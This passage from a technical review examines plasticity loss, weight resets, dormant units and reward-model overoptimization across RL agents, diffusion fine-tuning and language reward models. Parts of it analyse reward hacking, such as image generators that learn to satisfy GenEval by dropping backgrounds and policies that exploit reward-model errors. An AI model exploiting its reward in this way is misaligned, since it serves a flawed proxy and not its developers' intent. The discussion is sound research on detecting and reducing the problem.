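Averaged over both columns, AltNet beat SAC by 38%, periodic resets by 12% and the ensemble by 6%. Shrinking AltNet's two networks until they had as many weights as a single SAC network barely changed the results, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gains.

Resetting a reward model needn't cause such drops if developers retrain it between rounds, because they can wait to resume policy training until they have trained the new weights on the old labels. If the reward model updates while the policy trains, developers could use AltNet's solution and score outputs with the old reward model while they train its replacement.

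Resets of single units can cause instability as well. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, argue that giving a unit entirely new weights at once produces spikes in the gradient. Their method, CPR, instead moves units gradually toward random weights, and moves the less useful ones further. It measures a unit's usefulness u as the average size of the gradient on its incoming weights, divided by the layer average. At regular intervals, the incoming weights w become

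(1 − r) · w + r · ξ, with r = ρ · min(1, 2 / (1 + e^(κ(u − 1))))

where ξ is a new set of random weights. The outgoing weights shrink by the same factor, 1 − r. With the recommended ρ = 0.015 and κ = 16, a unit of average or below-average usefulness loses 1.5% of its old weights each time, and half of them after about 46 rounds. A unit 10% above average loses 0.5%, and one 50% above average loses only about 0.001%. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, had earlier used a similar principle, making larger changes to less useful units during every training step.

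McCutcheon and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse when the robot's return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed down for at least 4 million steps. CPR had no collapses in 15 runs, and every other method had some. With the threshold lowered to 4,000, CPR still had none, while plain Adam and each of the methods that fully reset units collapsed in more than 40% of runs. With the threshold raised to 10,000, ReDo also had none. But returns can't fall much below −2,000, so a run can drop that far only after its return has reached about 8,000.

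Continual backpropagation kept the share of dormant units almost as steady as CPR did, but its policies still collapsed, so preventing dormancy isn't enough to keep training stable. Full unit resets were also unreliable in a five-seed test on a sequence of robot-manipulation tasks. The final score was 0.145 with no resets, 0.137 with ReDo, 0.100 with continual backpropagation and 0.200 with CPR.

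### What an improvement proves

Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of plasticity loss is unknown, and they use performance as a stand-in for plasticity. By that definition, any reset that improves performance has restored plasticity. The practical question is whether the new weights helped because they could learn more, because they no longer encoded what the network had overfitted to, or because they were smaller.

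The last possibility would make resets a form of regularization. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) tested this by adding ordinary regularizers to SAC, which scored 501 on its own and 656 with resets. It scored 412 with an L2 penalty and 219 with dropout. They also tried eleven strengths of L2 penalty on the agent that had trained 100,000 times on its first 100 steps, and none helped it recover. But Sokar and colleagues found that weight decay worked as well as periodic resets on Atari, and on the ImageNet tasks an L2 penalty was enough to prevent the decline. Keeping weights small may therefore explain much of the benefit of resets in some settings and little in others.

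When Nikishin and colleagues reset layers to their original starting values, agents improved about as much as they did with new random values. The damage therefore came from something that happened during training, not from unlucky starting weights.

Some of that damage is specific to critics, which learn partly from their own predictions. In one robot task, a critic's predictions grew far too large and didn't return to normal without a reset. In another, the critic learned nothing useful even though about 2% of the stored attempts had reached the goal. A reward model trained on human comparisons doesn't use its own scores as targets, so it can't get this part of the benefit from resets.

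Restored plasticity and forgetting are the hardest to tell apart, because either could let a new network learn from data that the old one couldn't use. Plasticity injection provides the best evidence for restored plasticity. It keeps the old head and everything it had learned, so forgetting alone can't easily explain the result in Phoenix. Even so, the new head can learn to cancel the old head's mistakes, and the researchers describe lost plasticity only as their best interpretation.

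### Resetting the worst member of a reward ensemble

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, applied resets to reward models themselves. Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), trains a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to fly continuous vertical loops. It repeats four steps:

1. Collect preferences between pairs of 1.25-second clips, and add them to all the earlier ones.
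2. Test each of five reward networks on the new preferences, and reinitialize the one that does worst.
3. Retrain all five networks on the whole collection.
4. Train the policy with PPO until the next round.

REC uses the networks' disagreement in two ways. If two clips have mean rewards m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂ across the ensemble, the predicted chance that people prefer clip 1 is Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m₁ is one point higher than m₂, this chance is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, but 64% when both are 2. The policy also receives a random bonus that averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation, which encourages it to explore behavior on which the networks disagree.

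In the main experiments, a program labeled 1,000 pairs using a handcrafted reward, so that reward serves as the gold reward. The researchers added the parts of REC one at a time, with three seeds each. They ran the same comparison on walker-walk, a simulated walking task, with three reward networks instead of five.

| Training method | Quadrotor | Walker-walk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard preference training | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
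| With disagreement in the loss | 281.0 ± 187.4 | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 153.9 ± 174.2 | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
| With resets as well (full REC) | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |
| Trained directly on the handcrafted reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |

On the quadrotor, adding resets more than doubled the score. But the difference is only about twice its standard error, and with three seeds it could be due to chance. The score without resets was also unusually low, because adding the exploration bonus had reduced the average from 281.0 to 153.9. Full REC scored about 101 points higher than the version with neither the bonus nor resets, a difference of less than one standard error. On walker-walk, resets made little difference to the average.

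Merk and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to diversity among the networks. Without resets, the networks can come to agree, which leaves the policy with little exploration bonus. This fits the quadrotor task, where agents often failed to get past an initial half-flip. A reset network would disagree more with the others, encouraging the policy to explore more. If this explanation is right, a reset could help even when all five networks have kept their plasticity.

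The reward networks may also have lost plasticity. They make 100 passes over their data in every round, and resets helped SAC most when it trained repeatedly on the same experience. But REC picks the network that predicts the new preferences worst before training on them, which measures how well each network generalizes rather than how well it can still learn. Merk and colleagues didn't measure dormancy, and the usual dormancy score would have missed saturated units in these tanh networks.

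Each score is the highest gold reward reached during training, so it doesn't measure exploitability either. A policy that peaked and then began to exploit the reward model would keep its peak score, and a higher peak could come entirely from better exploration.

### A different kind of warm start

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that a reward model benefits from a warm start, meaning pretraining before any preferences arrive. During this phase, the agent explores by seeking states far from those it has already visited. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, then starts learning from preferences with the resulting weights. This finding need not conflict with REC's use of resets, because RIME compares a pretrained reward model with a random one, not continuing from the previous round's weights with resetting them.

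RIME also filters out preferences that are probably mistaken, and the warm start helps mainly by making this filter more accurate early on. Cheng and colleagues tested each part with five runs per setting, on a walking task and a task where a robot arm presses a button. They reversed 10% or 30% of the labels at random.

| Method | Walking, 10% wrong | Walking, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
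| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither part | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

With 30% of the labels wrong, the warm start added 52 points to the walking score without the filter and 284 with it. RIME's success therefore doesn't show that a reward model's old weights remain a good starting point after many rounds. It does suggest resetting a reward model to useful pretrained weights, where they exist, rather than random ones.

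RIME's filter could block corrections when a policy exploits the reward model, even if the reward model has lost no plasticity. RIME discards preferences on which the reward model's loss is too high, and reverses any with a loss above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. Suppose the reward model scores an exploit 7 points above a better clip, and a person correctly prefers the better one. The loss on that preference is just over 7, so RIME would reverse the label and train the reward model to favor the exploit even more. Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on random labeling errors, for which discarding or reversing high-loss labels makes sense.

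## Dormant neurons and overoptimization in image generation

Sokar and colleagues found that resetting dormant neurons helped Atari agents learn. When Zhang and colleagues did the same in 2024 while training an image generator against a reward model, overoptimization got worse, but resetting the active neurons reduced it. They concluded that dormant neurons protect against overoptimization. If so, some loss of plasticity would be useful.

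But the dormant units were in a critic, and the reward model was frozen, so the study can't show how lost plasticity affects a reward model. The study is still worth examining closely because it measured dormancy and overoptimization in the same runs.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 50 steps. At each step, a network takes the current noisy image x_t, the step number t and the text prompt c, and outputs the mean of a normal distribution. The next image, x_{t−1}, is a random draw from that distribution and has slightly less noise. The last step produces the finished image, x₀.

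This makes the diffusion model a policy. The state is the noisy image, step number and prompt, and the action is drawing the next image. Every draw has a known probability, so reinforcement learning can make the draws that led to high-scoring images more likely.

Reward models for images usually learn from finished images, so they can't score the steps in between. An earlier method, DDPO, therefore credits every step with the final score, R(x₀, c). Zhang and colleagues argue that the generator then overfits to features that appear in the last steps. Their method, Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO), credits each step with

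R(x₀, c) − R_φ(x_t, c)

where R_φ is the critic's prediction of the final score from the current noisy image. The critic trains beside the policy to reduce the squared error of this prediction. If half-finished rabbits like the current one usually end up with a score of 6, and this one ends up with 6.5, the step gets 0.5.

The critic reuses the reward model's image encoder and adds five layers with 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and 1 units. The policy uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a network and keeps its original weights fixed.

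In each epoch, the policy generated 256 images and TDPO made 100 updates, two for each denoising step. DDPO's original implementation makes two updates per epoch. Increasing this to 100 made DDPO learn faster but overoptimize more.

### Scoring images with other reward models

Zhang and colleagues had no gold reward in these experiments, so they trained the generator against one reward model and scored its images with another, a method they call cross-reward generalization. If only the first model's score keeps rising, the generator is probably overoptimizing.

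| Reward model used for training | Training prompts | Reward model used for the main evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic Score | 45 animal names | ImageReward |
| HPSv2 | 802 prompts from a preference dataset | PickScore |
| PickScore | 45 animal names | HPSv2 |

Plotting one score against the other compares methods at the same level of the trained reward, not after the same number of steps. In all three pairings, TDPO kept the other reward model's score higher than DDPO did. It also beat AlignProp, which passes the reward model's gradients back into the generator. The advantage held for eight animals that weren't in the training prompts, including lobster and octopus, and for more complicated prompts such as "Four wolves in the park".

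The images also differed visibly at an aesthetic score of about 7. AlignProp's images all had the same painted style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". TDPO's included both paintings and photographs, with backgrounds that suited the animal.

However, reward models can share flaws, and this evaluation wouldn't detect an exploit that works on both. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from the same kind of encoder, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that language reward models with the same pretraining share errors. Aesthetic Score and ImageReward are a better pair because their encoders differ. But Aesthetic Score rates only the image, while ImageReward also rates how well the image fits the prompt. ImageReward can therefore fall because the images no longer match the prompt, even if they really have become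 more beautiful.

The models used for evaluation are also imprecise. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most reward models trained on large sets of human preferences between images reach at most 65 to 70% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

### Resetting dormant, active and all units

Zhang and colleagues measured dormancy in the critic using Sokar and colleagues' score with a threshold of 0, which counts only completely silent units. The share of dormant units rose slowly during training. Every unit that was dormant at one check was still dormant at the next.

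They then trained versions of TDPO that reset different units, using Aesthetic Score as the reward. The version they recommend, TDPO-R, resets the critic's active units every 10 epochs.

| Units reset | Result, compared with no resets |
| --- | --- |
| Dormant units in the critic | More overoptimization |
| All units in the critic | More overoptimization, but less than with dormant units only |
| Active units in the critic | Less overoptimization |
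| Dormant units in the policy | No clear difference |
| Active units in the policy | The policy forgot what it had learned and barely improved |

Resetting dormant units lowered the share of dormant units in the critic, while resetting active units raised it, so more dormancy coincided with less overoptimization in these runs. Resetting active units also worked better than adding a KL penalty to TDPO.

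The policy had almost no dormant units at a threshold of 0. When resetting the policy's dormant units, the researchers raised the threshold to 0.1, which also counts nearly inactive units as dormant. They suggest that storing old experience in a replay buffer might prevent the forgetting that follows resets of active units, as it does for other agents.

They argue that dormant units act as "an adaptive regularization mechanism", while active units carry the primacy bias. Resetting the active units would therefore remove the bias and keep the regularization, while resetting the dormant units would remove the regularization and leave the bias.

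### Why the critic can't change the goal

The critic's prediction serves as a baseline, and a baseline that depends only on the current situation doesn't change the average update, however wrong it is.

In TDPO, the update for one denoising step is the average of

(R(x₀, c) − R_φ(x_t, c)) · ∇p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where p_θ is the current policy and p_old is the policy that generated the images. The prediction R_φ(x_t, c) is already fixed when the policy draws x_{t−1}, so it can come outside the average over possible draws. What remains is the average of ∇p_θ / p_old over draws from p_old. The p_old terms cancel, leaving the gradient of the total probability of all possible next images. That total is always 1, so its gradient is 0.

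Suppose the current noisy image is equally likely to turn into A or B. A leads to a final score of 7 and B to 5, and one weight sets the log-odds of drawing A. If b is the critic's prediction, drawing A changes this weight by 0.5 · (7 − b), and drawing B changes it by −0.5 · (5 − b).

| Critic's prediction b | Change if A is drawn | Change if B is drawn | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
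| 3 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct prediction removes all the noise, but the average push toward A is the same in every row. TDPO and DDPO therefore both optimize the frozen reward model's score for the finished image. Dormant units in the critic can't make that model's scores more accurate.

The paper's update formula subtracts the prediction for the current image, x_t, but its formal definition of the reward for a step uses the next image, x_{t−1}. The next image depends on the draw, so under that definition the cancellation would fail. A perfect critic would predict 7 for A and 5 for B, both changes would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. A critic too damaged to distinguish A from B would predict 6 for both and restore the push of 0.5, so damaging the critic would strengthen the optimization. TDPO raised its training reward faster than DDPO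 did, which fits the update formula better than the definition.

Even as a pure baseline, the critic can affect training in practice. Bad predictions make updates noisier, and the optimizer, a version of Adam, makes less progress per step when gradients are noisy. Zhang and colleagues also clip the policy's updates. If a draw's reward exceeded the prediction, clipping stops further increases in the draw's probability once it has risen by 0.01%, and if the reward fell short, clipping stops further decreases once it has fallen by 0.01%. A biased critic therefore changes which updates clipping removes, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

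In one experiment, they trained the generator on HPSv2 but gave the critic the encoder from Aesthetic Score, and the HPSv2 reward rose much less. The poor critic slowed learning, as the baseline argument implies it would.

### Other explanations for the resets

Noise alone does not seem to explain the results. Noisy updates move the generator away from its starting point without raising its score, so by the time a noisy run reaches an aesthetic score of 7, it may have lost more of what other reward models measure. This could explain why resetting all the critic's units made overoptimization worse, since it adds noise by wiping out the critic's predictions every 10 epochs. But resetting only the active units wipes out the predictions just as thoroughly, because silent units contribute nothing to them, and it reduced overoptimization.

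The comparison between those two resets is the best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view. Both resets erase what the critic has learned, and they differ mainly in whether the dormant units can become active again. Leaving those units dormant gave the better result.

Still, removing a unit whose output is always zero would leave every prediction unchanged, so such a unit can regularize the critic only by making it effectively smaller. If dormancy helped, a critic with fewer units from the start should do as well. The persistence of dormant units also does not show that the critic had learned something worth protecting, because dead ReLU units normally stay dormant whether or not that is useful.

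Another experiment in the paper's appendix is hard to reconcile with the regularization account. Zhang and colleagues replaced the critic's ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. Almost no leaky unit outputs exactly zero on every input, so at a threshold of 0 nearly every unit counts as active and TDPO-R resets almost the whole critic. Resetting the whole critic had made overoptimization worse than no resets when the units were ordinary ReLUs, but TDPO-R with leaky units did even better on PickScore than TDPO-R with ordinary ones. A critic with almost no dormant units should have done badly if those units were indispensable.

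A leaky unit can be nearly useless without being silent. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes classifying units by the size of their gradients rather than their activations, and reports that this works across activation functions and in diffusion models. Resetting units based on their gradients would show whether the leaky critic also had units that had stopped learning, and whether leaving those units alone reduced overoptimization.

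The result could also be due to chance. The paper lists a single random seed, 42, for every method. It presents the outcome as a surprise, so nobody had predicted which resets would help. Four runs would come out in some order even if the resets had no effect, and scoring the same runs with three reward models doesn't provide three independent tests. The main comparison of resets also used only one training reward, Aesthetic Score. The code is public in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' repository *Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO)* (2024), so other researchers can repeat the comparison with more seeds and add a smaller critic that is never reset.

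### A better critic doesn't stop reward hacking

Later work tests the related prediction that a better critic should reduce overoptimization if a faulty critic is the main cause. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a critic from the diffusion model itself. This critic predicts the final reward directly from the noisy internal representation that the policy works on, whereas Zhang and colleagues' critic first has to turn that representation into a picture and pass it through an encoder. Early in denoising, these pictures are blurry and unlike an encoder's usual inputs.

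Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a newer version of HPSv2 with four different critics. The reward rose from 0.173 to 0.391 with their critic, and to between 0.332 and 0.361 with critics built from ordinary image encoders or from the reward model itself.

The generator still hacked its rewards. When trained on GenEval, an automatic check that an image contains the objects the prompt asks for, it drew the right objects but simplified or left out the background. The researchers remark that a stronger optimizer makes flaws in the reward more visible. Training on GenEval and a human-preference reward together delayed the problem and made it less severe, but with long enough training the generator could still come to rely mainly on shortcuts.

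Liang and colleagues also found that a KL penalty mostly slowed the hacking. At similar rewards, images from runs with and without the penalty showed similar faults. Gao and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that, for language models, the penalty works much like early stopping. These findings make Zhang and colleagues' comparison less impressive, since a KL penalty may be easy to beat at equal reward. However, Liang and colleagues judged hacking by looking at the images and didn't track dormant units, so their study isn't a replication of Zhang and colleagues' work.

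One of their results might involve plasticity. Training the critic alone before the policy started learning improved the final GenEval score, but longer pretraining improved it less.

| Critic pretraining | Final GenEval score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.542 |
| 15 iterations | 0.639 |
| 50 iterations | 0.614 |
| 100 iterations | 0.593 |

A critic that trains for longer on the starting policy's images may overfit them and adapt less well when the images change. This would be a form of primacy bias. Liang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the differences between 15, 50 and 100 iterations are small enough that they could be noise.

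### Dormancy and repetitive prompts

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about dormant units. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to rewrite people's prompts so that Stable Diffusion, which they left unchanged, would produce better images. The reward combined the improvement in aesthetic score with a measure of how well the image fitted the original request, both computed with frozen models.

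They used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to a target value, instead of only maximizing the reward. The target was the prompt's probability under the starting language model times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β = 0.05. Such a policy should write many different good prompts, but its prompts became increasingly similar while the share of dormant units rose steadily.

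To revive the dormant units, Yun and colleagues reinitialized the last layer of a separate network every 2,000 steps. This network estimates the "flow" through each unfinished prompt, which is the total target value of all the prompts that could follow from it. They also trained more often on high-reward prompts from a replay buffer and supplied part of the reward at each word instead of only at the end.

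The table shows the results of removing each part, averaged over four seeds. Diversity is the average distance between 16 rewritten versions of the same prompt. The COCO prompts are captions of photographs, and the ChatGPT prompts are very short descriptions such as "A boat sails on a lake."

| Method | Reward, COCO | Diversity, COCO | Reward, ChatGPT | Diversity, ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
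| Full method | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Without resets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Without extra training on high-reward prompts | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Without rewards at each word | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Yun and colleagues attribute the repetitive prompts partly to lost plasticity. But when they removed resets from the full method, a large share of units went dormant and the prompts stayed almost as diverse, especially on the ChatGPT set. Giving rewards at each word increased diversity far more than resets did. So although dormancy and repetition rose together in the plain GFlowNet, dormancy can't have been the main cause.

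Resets improved the reward more, raising it from 0.70 to 0.88 on COCO, but they had to be mild. After a reset of the whole flow network, the policy didn't recover its high-scoring prompts. Resetting just 0.01% of the policy's own units also gave poor results, as did resetting the last layer every 1,000 steps instead of every 2,000.

The flow network has more influence on the policy than a baseline does. In the simplest version, the policy learns to choose each continuation in proportion to its estimated flow. If two continuations have true flows of 6 and 2, the policy should choose the first 75% of the time. If the network estimates both flows at 6, the policy learns to choose each continuation half the time. A flow network that stops learning can therefore give the policy the wrong target, which TDPO's critic can't do.

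The two studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the images still scored well on other reward models. Yun and colleagues measured the reward they were training on, and found that restoring plasticity raised it. But optimizing a frozen reward more strongly can also exploit its errors more. Yun and colleagues also showed that the rewritten prompts work with other image generators, but that doesn't test whether the prompts exploit the reward.

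### Dropout in the reward model

Kevin Clark and colleagues came closer to testing whether inactive units protect a reward model, because they switched off units in the reward model itself. They used dropout, which disables a random selection of units each time the network runs. According to Jena and colleagues, the generator's images collapsed into a narrow set even with dropout rates above 0.95.

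Jena and colleagues explain why. The random selection of units doesn't depend on the image, so a generator that maximizes its average reward is maximizing

r̃(x) = average over all selections u of r_u(x)

where r_u is the reward model with only the units in u switched on. This average is a fixed function of the image x. Dropout replaces one reward function with another, and the new one also has a highest-scoring image for the generator to find.

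Suppose dropout leaves one of two halves of a reward model active, with equal probability. One half gives image A a score of 8 and the other gives it a 2, while both give image B a 4. A averages 5 and B averages 4, so a generator trained on the average learns to produce A, even though one half scores it below B. The disagreement suggests that A's score may be wrong, but averaging discards that information. Using the lower score for each image would favor B.

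In a linear reward model, dropout wouldn't change how images rank by average score. If every feature has the same 5% chance of staying on, each feature's average contribution shrinks to 5% of what it was, and so does every image's average score.

The same argument covers units that are permanently dormant. A reward model with a third of its units silent is still a fixed function with a highest-scoring image. Whether that image is better or worse than before depends on what the silent units used to detect. Unlike with dropout, the same units are off every time, so features can disappear from the score completely instead of being scaled down. Clark and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against the idea that inactivity generally protects a reward model, but it doesn't rule out that losing particular units could help.

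Jena and colleagues also use the term "reward hacking" more broadly than overoptimization. They prove that if nothing limits the generator, the best strategy for any reward with a single maximum is to produce the highest-scoring image every time. This is true even of a perfect reward. If people liked one picture of a rabbit best, always drawing it would maximize the gold reward too. The proof explains why images lose diversity but not why they become worse by the standard people care about.

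A KL penalty with coefficient λ changes the best strategy to multiplying each image's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At λ = 0.5, an image that scores one point higher than another becomes about seven times as likely relative to it as before, but the lower-scoring image can still appear. The right λ depends on the generator. Jena and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion v1.4 broke down at penalties that worked well for the larger SDXL, and each value they tried took 32 GPU hours.

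Their own remedy combines the original and trained generators when producing an image, without changing the reward model or the training. Early denoising steps settle the image's overall composition and later ones add detail, so the method starts with the original generator's predictions and gradually shifts to the trained generator's. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred the resulting images to those from the trained generator alone, for both diversity and quality. Much of the lost diversity could therefore be recovered after training, without fixing the reward model's flaws.

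## How much training a language reward model needs before plasticity falls

Most of the networks known to lose plasticity were trained for a very long time on small problems, such as thousands of image tasks or millions of steps of simulated walking. Language reward models are much larger and usually train on one or a few batches of comparisons, so their training may be too short to cause the same loss.

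### Eight languages in a loop

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) measured how long transformer language models can train before their plasticity falls. The models had 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding the embedding table. Each model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in 5 billion tokens of English. It then did the same in Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian before starting again with English.

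The test language was Vietnamese, which isn't closely related to any of the eight. At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the network on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded the area under its loss curve, and discarded the copy. A smaller area means faster learning. They reset the optimizer before every language, so any decline had to come from the weights.

At first, most of the networks got better at learning Vietnamese, because some of what they had learned from the other languages carried over. The area shrank by 0.5% in the 53M network and by more than 1.5% in the 314M one. But it eventually began to grow in every network, right after the first cycle in the two smallest and only after the seventh in the 83M network, which by then had trained on 280 billion tokens.

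The decline is small. The area also varies by up to 2% depending on which language a network has just learned, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that this often hid the loss of plasticity. To date the onset more precisely, they tested after Chinese and German as well as Russian, since these three languages affect the test similarly, and smoothed the results. They then fitted

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

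where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins.

| Parameters | Tokens before the decline | Tokens according to the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5M | 30 billion | 22 billion |
| 12M | 30 billion | 47 billion |
| 27M | 80 billion | 93 billion |
| 39M | 90 billion | 124 billion |
| 53M | 270 billion | 160 billion |
| 83M | 270 billion | 230 billion |
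| 106M | 310 billion | 281 billion |
| 314M | 590 billion | 692 billion |

By this formula, doubling a network's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale brings diminishing returns. The evidence for diminishing returns is weaker than the evidence for the delay, because the exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and is less than two standard errors from 1, the value at which the delay would grow in proportion to size.

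All of these networks trained on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number, which gives the best model for a given amount of computing power. That number is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 10 billion for the largest network with its embedding table included. Zyphra, the company where the researchers work, says in its summary, *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, that plasticity generally declines after that point.

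Plasticity fell even when the data didn't change. The three smallest networks also became worse at learning Vietnamese when they were trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. The 27M network fell below its first test result after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens of the mixture but after 40 billion of the alternating languages.

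Abrupt task changes may still worsen plasticity loss. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that plasticity loss was less of a problem when tasks changed gradually. A policy's outputs usually change gradually during training, so a reward model that developers update often may face less abrupt changes than a network switched directly from Japanese to Spanish.

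Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause of the plasticity loss inside the networks. Weights tended to grow, but in the 106M network they shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while its learning was getting worse. Dormant units accumulated in particular layers, reaching more than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53M network and nearly 80% in one layer of the 106M network. But in the 12M network, which lost the most plasticity, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

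They also examined attention heads, which control how much each token's representation draws on earlier tokens in a transformer. They called a head collapsed if its attention entropy was below a tenth of the maximum, roughly equivalent to an even split between two tokens. They called it lazy if its entropy was above nine tenths, equivalent to an even split among 500 or more. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53M network and less common in the 106M one, though both networks lost plasticity.

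### Comparing amounts of training

Suppose a reward model trains on 45,000 comparisons, a realistic number for a research project, and each contains 1,000 tokens, for a total of 45 million. The 83M network trained on about 6,000 times as many tokens before its plasticity fell. Even if the reward model trained for ten rounds of the same length, each continuing from the last, the 83M network's total would be more than 600 times larger. Under the formula, a reward model with 7 billion parameters would start to lose plasticity at 9 trillion tokens, which is 200,000 times the 45 million in one round.

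Commercial reward models can train on much more data. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes a reward model trained on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then 350,000 better ones. If each sample is a comparison of 1,000 tokens, the total is 4.35 billion tokens, about one sixty-fourth of what the 83M network needed before its plasticity fell.

The number of updates may matter more than the number of tokens, because training damages a network by changing its weights. The 83M network received about 530,000 updates in seven cycles. The batch sizes in *Command A* imply at most 26,000 for Cohere's reward model, which narrows the gap to a factor of about 20. But the reward model's peak learning rate was 35 times lower than the 83M network's, and 470 times lower in the second stage. Larger networks need smaller steps anyway, so the comparison is rough,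 but it suggests that counting updates alone understates the gap.

Even short training can change plasticity. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on a simple two-turn game for only 64 updates. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both then learned a new task. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers improved by an average of 4.0 percentage points more, and it did better in all eight pairs. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as those with unrelated rewards, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of answer-dependent rewards. These models were policies, but there is no obvious reason why a reward model would need billions of tokens of training before its plasticity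 changed at all.

### Counting the pretraining

A serious objection to these token counts is that the language model a reward model starts from may already have trained on trillions of tokens, and may have lost plasticity before reward training begins. Llama-3-8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the formula predicts that a network of that size starts losing plasticity at 9 to 10 trillion. Many public reward models are built on the Llama 3 family. However, the prediction is weak because it extrapolates to a network more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment.

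Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of long pretraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on general benchmarks. Its performance had fallen to the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

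Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count this as plasticity loss and note that it fits their formula, which predicts onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. But most of it looks like forgetting. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, the models that had been pretrained longer lost more of their old abilities. The same happened when the models were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate.

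Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain this through curvature. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of Δ. Doubling the curvature doubles the forgetting for the same change in weights. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, some with the standard optimizer and some with one that seeks flatter regions, and then fine-tuned them on computer code. The pretraining loss rose by 0.5 in the standard models and by 0.1 in the flatter ones. This comparison was at equal loss on the code, so both kinds had learned the new task equally well and differed only in how much they forgot.

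Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, even describe overtrained models as "shifted towards plasticity," because they lose old features but also pick up new ones more readily. They trace the problem to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining. In one 3-billion-parameter model, estimated curvature stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate fell, and forgetting rose at the same time. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept their learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so their networks probably declined for a different reason, and the match with OLMo-1B may be a coincidence.

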